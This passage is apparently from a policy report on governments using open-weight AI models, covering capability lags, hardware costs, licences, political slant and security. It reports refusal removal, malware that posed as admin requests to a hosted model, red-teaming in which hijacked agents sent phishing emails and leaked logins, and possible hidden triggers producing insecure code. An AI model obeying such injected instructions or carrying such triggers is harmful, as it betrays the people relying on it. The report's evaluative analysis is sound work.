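EdgeRunner 20B is the only open-weight model in the table with a publicly known version stripped of its refusals, and the company made that version for a study. There is good evidence that the U.S. military wants open-weight models, some evidence that companies have adapted them for it, and very little evidence that troops use stripped ones.

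### Other governments

Both the state user and the model are publicly known in only a few cases outside China and the United States. One is the test at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where an official tried a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had stripped of its refusals.

The court's experiment is an unusually direct example of a state body trying a stripped model. The court wanted accurate translations of criminal rulings, which no vendor had forbidden. Countries with no AI developer of their own may often start using stripped models this way, for ordinary work that a general-purpose model handles badly.

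In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed malware called LameHug to Ukrainian government bodies. The team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent written instructions to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which returned commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents.

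The attackers did not need to strip the model of refusals, because each instruction looked like a routine request from a system administrator and did not show that the computer belonged to someone else. They reached the model through the hosting site Hugging Face instead of running their own copy, which left them exposed to the host's controls. The case shows that hackers probably working for a state used an open-weight model in an attack, but the model added little, since the commands it wrote are easy to write by hand.

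Public evidence this specific is hard to find for Israel, Iran or India. When a report says only that an army uses "AI" or a chatbot, readers can't tell whether the army is using a closed service, an open-weight model or a system of its own.

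## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models available to the public. Nearly all of these estimates concern Chinese models. In early December 2026, one measure put the leading Chinese open-weight model three months behind and the leading American one about six months behind.

### Counting the months

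To measure the lag, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same tests and look up when a closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score.

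On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. A lag counted back from today grows by a day each day until someone publishes better weights, so researchers can correctly report different lags for the same model, depending on the date they count from. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

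The best closed models also improve in jumps. A difference of a point or two in score can change which closed model counts as the match and shift the estimated lag by weeks.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, based on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index of general capability and measured the time since the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. It refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is lenient. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same data gave an average lag of six months.

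### Different tests, different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was two to eight months behind closed models, depending on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

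CAISI had committed itself in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulties of the tasks by finding the values that best fitted the models' results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then compared the models' abilities with their release dates.

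On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in mathematics, at 96% to 97% and 96% to 100% respectively, but the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate strong models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks, and says its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

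GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. CAISI judged it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, four points below the older Opus 4.6. On the private PortBench, it scored 42%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. A ministry whose software is very unlike public benchmarks should expect a gap closer to the 18 points on PortBench.

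The gap depends partly on the kind of work. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, reports that Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of website code but scored 92 points below Claude Fable 5 on a test of professional office work. On the usual scale for such rankings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, a difference that would matter to an analyst searching seized documents. Vendors ran most of the tests that Mozilla compares.

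Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by about seven months on questions about photographs of furniture assembly, which test visual and spatial reasoning. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for military planning or intelligence analysis, so governments have to infer the lag from tests of other skills.

### Hacking

The British and American institutes have studied hacking most closely. AISI based its July 2026 estimate on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

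AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. The result also doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

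AISI based its range of four to seven months on only these two models. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the newer range did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made that April.

UK AISI and CAISI reported that in a joint test in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

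The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the US models also gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, which Kimi K3 never did. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on this one benchmark.

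The institutes turned off the filters around the US models for this test. A government that can only rent the public versions would get less help with hacking than the tested versions could give, so the practical gap between open-weight and closed models may be smaller than the one measured.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's own figures. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a third test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

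*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) combined several cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that this lag is measured back from the time of writing. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, when the lag would have been about two months shorter, which agrees with AISI's estimate.

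In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had matched the best closed models from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed broadly the same, although open-weight models had become considerably more capable. Open-weight developers therefore took about half a year to reproduce the jump in capability that closed models made that spring.

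Open-weight models' low prices partly make up for their lag. At the developers' list prices in July, one run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hacking unit can try many times and keep the attempt that works, but an analyst who asks for 70 assessments of an enemy's intentions can't test them in the same way to see which is right.

### Stripped models would trail further

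These lags come from tests of models that still had their refusal training. CAISI says it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 or its rivals with refusals removed. AISI's testers got past the few refusals they encountered, so refusals probably lowered the open-weight scores very little.

Removing refusals can make a model less accurate, which would add to the lag. The loss was close to zero in some experiments and more than a tenth in others. Even a few points can equal months of lag. On SWE-Bench Verified, four points separated GLM-5.2 from a closed model released four months earlier. A hacking unit could often avoid this loss by using the model unedited, since the leading open-weight models already attempt hacking tasks.

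### Governments that won't use Chinese models

A government may distrust Chinese models because they could have hidden behaviour or a political slant, or it may find depending on them embarrassing. Among American open-weight models, its best choice on 3 December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo. On the index that Raschka used, Ergo scored 323, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Ergo's score 177 days earlier and Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

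Avoiding Chinese weights therefore added almost three months to the lag, nearly doubling it. The added lag had been longer until two days before, when Amazon published Ergo's weights. The estimates from CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI's cyber index all concern Chinese models, so they understate the lag for a government that has ruled those out.

The US military can easily accept this disadvantage because several American companies sell it closed models on terms it accepts. If it wanted an open-weight fallback from NVIDIA or Reflection, that model would probably be more than 177 days behind, since Ergo led the American open-weight models on this index. The disadvantage matters more to a country that distrusts China, has no leading developer of its own and cannot get a closed model on acceptable terms. Such a country would also depend on a few American companies continuing to publish their weights.

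### From months to ability

Time horizons offer one way to estimate how much less a model can do when it lags by a given number of months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

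If an open-weight model is where the closed frontier stood some months ago, its time horizon should be

27 hours ÷ 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

For a lag of three months, the divisor is 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, which gives 15 hours. For seven months it is about 3.8, which gives seven hours. The table's last two columns show how far the open-weight model falls short of the closed one now and 3.6 months later, if both keep improving at the same rate.

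| Lag | Example | Times shorter | Time horizon | Shortfall now | Shortfall after 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 1.8 | 15 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 months | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 2.2 | 12 hours | 15 hours | 29 hours |
| 177 days | Amazon's Ergo, general index | 3.1 | 9 hours | 18 hours | 36 hours |
| 7 months | GLM-5.2, simulated attack | 3.8 | 7 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
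| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 4.7 | 6 hours | 21 hours | 42 hours |

So if the lag in months stays constant, the ratio between the task lengths the models can handle also stays constant, but the gap in hours grows. With a lag of seven months, the open-weight model can always handle tasks about a quarter as long as the closed model can. Today the open-weight model can handle tasks of 7 hours and the closed model tasks of 27 hours. After one more doubling, those figures would be 14 and 54 hours.

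These are rough conversions, not test results. They assume that the doubling time stayed the same throughout the lag, and that a lag measured on a general index, or on hacking, also holds for METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. The second assumption may understate how far open-weight models lag, because GLM-5.2 trailed by more on AISI's long simulated attack than on the short tasks. A model that succeeds half the time is also not reliable enough for much government work, and both kinds of model would have shorter time horizons if the standard were nine successes in ten.

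The same lag in months means a larger gap in task length when closed models improve faster. Mozilla used METR's earlier data to estimate that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag makes those tasks 2.3 times as long. Mozilla also estimated that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. At Mozilla's rates, open-weight models would catch up within a year, but they would not catch up if the time horizon of closed models doubles every 3.6 months.

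A growing gap matters more for some jobs than for others. Once open-weight models can translate a letter well, a better closed model adds little. In hacking, a target that uses the best closed models to find and fix its flaws may stay ahead of an attacker using an open-weight one. But many targets fix their flaws more slowly, and a government doesn't need the best model to attack them. Researchers at Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

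### What could narrow or widen the lag

Open-weight developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger closed ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could widen the lag by detecting and blocking customers who distill their models.

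Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks.

Kimi K3's scores fit the explanation but don't prove that Moonshot distilled Fable. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, which might be long enough for a late stage of training but hardly for more. Filters also don't seem to hold open-weight models back for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks a few months later, and Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking skills emerged during its own post-training.

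*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer starts a new era by finding a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and copy it. By the paper's measurements, open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era, but this trend rests on only three eras. The lag behind the best closed models could still be steady, because closed developers keep improving while others catch up with their first attempt.

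The lag would widen quickly if developers stopped publishing weights. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, although both companies built their reputations partly on open-weight models. If no better open-weight model followed Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would grow by a day every day. After a year at the rate of progress METR measured, the best closed model could complete tasks about 18 times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro could, instead of 1.8 times.

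Developers can also hold back a single skill. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. The model's result on AISI's networks suggests that the cut had a limited effect, though the model might have done better without it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. If Chinese developers went further and kept their strongest hacking models to themselves, foreign governments would lose a source of such models, though Beijing could still ask for access.

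### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones that companies have released or at least let outsiders test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as another reason the true gap may be larger than its estimate. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies said that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish scores that would let readers compare those models with Kimi or Ergo.

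The size of the hidden gap is therefore a guess. If the best private model were three months ahead of the best public one, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind the private model, and the tasks it could complete would be 3.2 times shorter. Distillation would not help close the hidden gap, because a competitor can't collect answers from a model it can't access.

How much a government loses by switching to open-weight models depends on which closed models it could otherwise use. The US National Security Agency used versions of Mythos that most customers could not get, so it would have lost more by switching than public estimates of the gap suggest. Most other governments have no such access, so the right comparison for them is with publicly released closed models.

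## What a state must supply for itself

A government that downloads an open-weight model has to supply for itself what the price of a closed model usually covers: the chips, the engineers who maintain the model and much of the testing before each new version. The burden depends heavily on the model's size, and the best open-weight models are very large.

### Chips for the largest models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. NVIDIA's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 20 chips. Moonshot released the weights in a format that takes up about half a byte per parameter, which reduces this to roughly 1,400 GB and 10 chips.

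According to Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 groups of weights, called experts, but uses only 16 of them for each token, so 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory.

In practice, ten chips are too few. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the weights and found that they take up 1,561 GB, which requires 12 H200s. That would leave only about 11 GB free on each chip as working memory for the text the model is processing. AMD, which makes rival chips, calculates that a single million-token prompt takes up about 15.5 GB on each chip of an eight-chip machine. H200s usually come eight to a machine, so the practical minimum is two machines.

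| Basis | Chips for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one byte per parameter | 20 H200s |
| Arithmetic, half a byte per parameter | 10 H200s |
| Size of the published files | 12 H200s |
| vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set-up guide | 16 H200s |
| NVIDIA's set-up guide | 32 H200s |
| Moonshot's advice for heavy use, as reported by the hosting company Northflank | 64 or more chips |

Newer chips have more memory and are much faster. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a free program for running language models, reports that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300s. One Hugging Face user got 16.8 tokens per second from H200s when serving a single person, while vLLM reached 118 on 16 newer chips, and 370 with a small second model that guesses several tokens ahead. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so at 16.8 tokens per second an analyst would wait about ten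 minutes for 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

A model with 20 billion parameters, such as EdgeRunner 20B, is 140 times smaller. Its weights take up 20 GB at one byte each and 10 GB at half a byte, so it can run on a single graphics card or a well-equipped laptop. A unit can carry that in a vehicle, unlike two racks of data-centre machines and their power supply.

### What the price of a run leaves out

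In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. The open-weight models were also cheaper on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

These are the prices the developers charge to run the models on their own servers. A government that left its vendor to protect its secrets would not send its requests to DeepSeek in China. The institute used other hosts and notes that real computing costs may differ.

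DeepSeek's price also depends on reusing stored results. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of the input is text the model has already processed. A host that has stored the results can skip most of the computation. CAISI's spring 2026 record of DeepSeek's prices lists $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $0.0145 per million stored tokens, 120 times less. A government that runs its own copy must set up this storage and supply the memory for it. vLLM had to redesign how its software stores these results for Kimi K3.

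A state pays for its chips even when they are idle. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older NVIDIA chips for $64 an hour, a spot price for spare capacity. Running them all year at that price would cost about $560,000. If staff use them for only 40 hours a week, each hour of use costs about $270. A classified network can't sell the idle hours to other customers, as a commercial host can. The rental price also excludes the secure building, cleared staff and spare parts that a classified network requires.

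A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low total cost, because a weaker model may need more tokens for the same task. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on problems that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Software, staff and data

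A state needs a good deal of software to turn the weights into a useful assistant. This software divides the work among the chips, puts requests into the format the model expects, and passes the model's commands to tools such as search engines or code editors. Much of it is free, including vLLM, which could run Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights. But according to vLLM's guide, the model occasionally writes tool calls in a format the software can't read, so the guide recommends checking each call and retrying if necessary. An agent might not recover from such a failure halfway through a long task, whereas a person chatting with the model would notice it at once.

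vLLM's standard command for starting Kimi K3 also includes an option that lets program code published alongside the weights run on the server. A ministry that copies the command without reading that code is trusting Moonshot with its computers as well as its answers.

A state needs its own staff to fix any technical problems. The Hugging Face user first tried vLLM on 16 H200s and expected the weights to use about 98 GB on each chip, but a software fault made them use 130 GB. Doubling the number of chips should have halved the figure, but it fell only to 127 GB. The user found the cause by comparing several set-ups, then switched to other software. On a classified network, the person troubleshooting needs a security clearance and can't post the error messages on a public forum.

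CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows the kind of testing involved. After installing the model on rented chips, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the installation was not making the model worse. It also found that mathematics scores dropped by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A government that skipped these checks could blame the model, or its own removal of refusals, for a loss caused by a badly worded prompt. Governments would have to repeat the checks for every new model and after each edit.

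Public weights contain little of the knowledge a military most wants. "There is no training set for World War Three," Andrew Markoff of Smack Technologies told Defense One. He argues that the necessary knowledge is not in the manuals and that developers have to get it from experienced people. He sells models built this way, but EdgeRunner's reliance on veterans to write its tests is consistent with his claim. Soon after the break with Anthropic, the US Army announced Project Aria, an effort to develop and deploy AI for its own operational problems. A closed vendor wouldn't have this knowledge either, but a state that moves to open weights has to gather it without the help of a vendor's engineers.

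### Political slant

A government that uses Chinese models has to consider what their developers trained into them, including any political slant. CAISI measures slant by asking a model questions on sensitive subjects and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. In November 2025, CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

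An earlier CAISI test with different questions gave lower figures. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so the slant is in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's servers, and it would remain if a government ran the model on its own network.

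CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The difference between languages still matters to any buyer. An intelligence analyst who questions a model in Chinese about Chinese documents will see more of the slant than a colleague working in English, so testing only in English would miss much of it.

### Hidden behaviour

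Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes 30,250 tests in which the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek R1 50 programming tasks, each worded 121 ways and run five times. When the prompt had no extra details, 19% of the code had security flaws. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open-weight model on the same baseline. The Hacker News (2025) reports that R1 produced code with severe flaws 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

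The flaws could be a side effect of training the model to treat Tibet as a hostile subject. The result doesn't show that anyone at DeepSeek planted them, and a saboteur would probably have wanted a bigger effect than eight percentage points. But a government whose programmers write about such subjects would get worse code without knowing why.

Choosing an American base model does not necessarily avoid the problem. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* also covers a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. That model showed much the same biases, and they were often more extreme. A buyer therefore needs to know who built the base model and where its later training data came from.

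A developer could also train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase or date, and then to write insecure code or give bad advice. Running the model on an offline network would stop it from sending secrets to its developer, but not from giving bad advice. CrowdStrike's test was large, but its 121 wordings cover only a tiny fraction of what users might type.

Experiments on Llama and gpt-oss showed that further training can remove refusals. CAISI and CrowdStrike tested models as the developers had released them, so their results don't show whether further training would also remove political slant or politically triggered coding flaws. A government could check for a change in slant by asking a model the same political questions before and after retraining. It can't check for a hidden trigger this way, because it doesn't know which phrase to try. It can limit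 the damage a trigger could do by having people, or a second model from another country, review the code, and by giving agents access only to the systems they need.

Closed models could contain hidden behaviour too, and their customers can't examine the weights. A government with its own copy of an open-weight model can at least test the model for as long as it likes without revealing to the developer what it is looking for.

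### How easily outsiders can hijack an agent

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, documents or websites that an agent reads, and they hijack the agent if it follows them. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

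Newer open-weight models can do much better. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. As in CAISI's tests of refusals, only the closed models ran with filters.

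CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common.

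Open weights also help an attacker. A foreign intelligence service that learns which model a ministry uses can download the same one and practise on it until an attack succeeds, with no vendor watching for suspicious requests. The attack might well work on the ministry's copy even if that copy has been fine-tuned. CAISI tested the unedited GLM-5.2, so a government that removed the refusals would need to test again for hijacking before giving an agent access to real email.

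### What the state gets in return

A government's requests to a model can reveal whom the government is watching and what it plans. If it hosts the model itself, those requests never reach the developer, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. The government can also train its copy on classified records and run it offline, for example on a ship.

No vendor can change or withdraw the model, so a ministry's test results remain valid as long as the ministry doesn't change the model or its software. An agency with an open-weight model already installed could also keep working, at a lower standard, during a gap like the nearly six months the Pentagon took to replace Claude.

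These advantages can matter more than a few points on a benchmark. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that users liked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even though better models existed. The brief also finds that Chinese developers have moved to more permissive licences. R1's licence allows nearly any use, modification or redistribution.

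### Large states, small states and single units

For the United States or China, the computing cost is minor. Running Hyperstack's 32 chips for a year would cost well under 1% of the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic. Either government would probably have more trouble finding engineers with security clearances than finding the money.

China doesn't have to depend on American chips to run its best open-weight models. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Huawei and Alibaba announced that their own chips supported it, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026). Such announcements don't show how fast the model runs on those chips or how many of the chips the army can get.

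A medium-sized state with a capable AI industry can build a smaller model itself and avoid concerns about using a foreign one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, intended to give the country its own AI. On a test of Korean office work, it scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than six times larger. The developers reported this result themselves and had trained the model for this kind of work, so it is little evidence of how well the model would do at hacking or intelligence analysis. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 125 GB and fit easily on two H200s.

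A small state without such an industry has harder choices. It could afford the two to four machines that Kimi K3 needs, but it would have to find engineers to run them and trust a Chinese developer. It could instead rent machines abroad, but it would give up some of the privacy it wanted. For narrower tasks, it could use a smaller model, as Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court does. The court's 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter and fits on one H200.

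A single military unit can run a 20-billion-parameter model but is unlikely to have anyone who can prepare one. A central office would have to choose the model, remove its refusals, train it on military material, test it and deliver updates to machines that are often offline. It would also have to plan for the capture of a machine, because an enemy who took an unencrypted laptop would get the weights and whatever the model had learned from classified documents.

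## Attempts to block the workaround

Developers have tried to keep control of downloaded models through licence terms and training that is hard to undo, and US officials have debated limits on the weights themselves. All these measures work better against an ordinary user than against a state, which can spend more, keep trying for longer and claim legal protections that a private company lacks.

### What the licences allow

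Meta has the strictest terms of the well-known open-weight developers. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and its *Use Policy* for Llama 3 both forbid uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The Llama 4 policy also prohibits creating malicious code and removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures". An army that stripped Llama 4 of its refusals would therefore break the policy by removing them and again by using the model, even for routine work such as translating weather reports.

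DeepSeek used to have a similar ban. The licence for its early models (DeepSeek, 2023) prohibited using them "For military use in any way" and required anyone who passed on a modified version to impose the same restriction. DeepSeek (2026) released the weights of V4 under the MIT License, which does not limit what people use the software for. Customers who use V4 through the company's servers are subject to separate terms, which impose more conditions than the licence for the weights.

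OpenAI does the same. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI releases the two models under Apache 2.0, another permissive standard licence, along with a usage policy. The *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long and requires only that users "comply with all applicable law". OpenAI said that its contract with the Pentagon limited autonomous killing and spying on Americans, but the gpt-oss policy has no such limits. The US military would face fewer conditions if it downloaded OpenAI's weights than if it bought OpenAI's service.

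The Kimi K3 licence on Hugging Face has no military clause either. Users must obey applicable laws and may modify the model as they wish. The other conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to language models and earns more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 commercially. Very large commercial products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a defence ministry that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff needs no such agreement, but a large cloud company hosting the model for the ministry probably would.

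| Terms | Military use | Removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Forbidden, unless Meta makes an exception | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek's 2023 licence | Forbidden | Not mentioned, and fine-tuning allowed |
| DeepSeek V4 | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |

Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss already had the "any lawful use" terms that Hegseth demanded from Anthropic in January 2026. A clause requiring compliance with applicable law does little to restrict a state, because the law already binds the state and its legislature can change much of it.

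### Meta's exception for the US military

In early November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defence and national security. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring the models to government, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, and IBM was supplying it to agencies that ran their own data centres.

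Meta kept the military ban in its policy. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* describes the change as an exception to the policy, which a spokesperson said would also cover Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban was still in the policy for Llama 4, which Meta released the following year. A military may therefore use the models only if Meta approves of its government.

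The announcement came days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama. According to Deccan Herald, the report had made Meta's executives more worried that governments would regulate open models harshly. The timing suggests that Meta wanted to show the US government that open models could help the United States as well as China, though a programme with 14 partners must have taken more than a few days to arrange.

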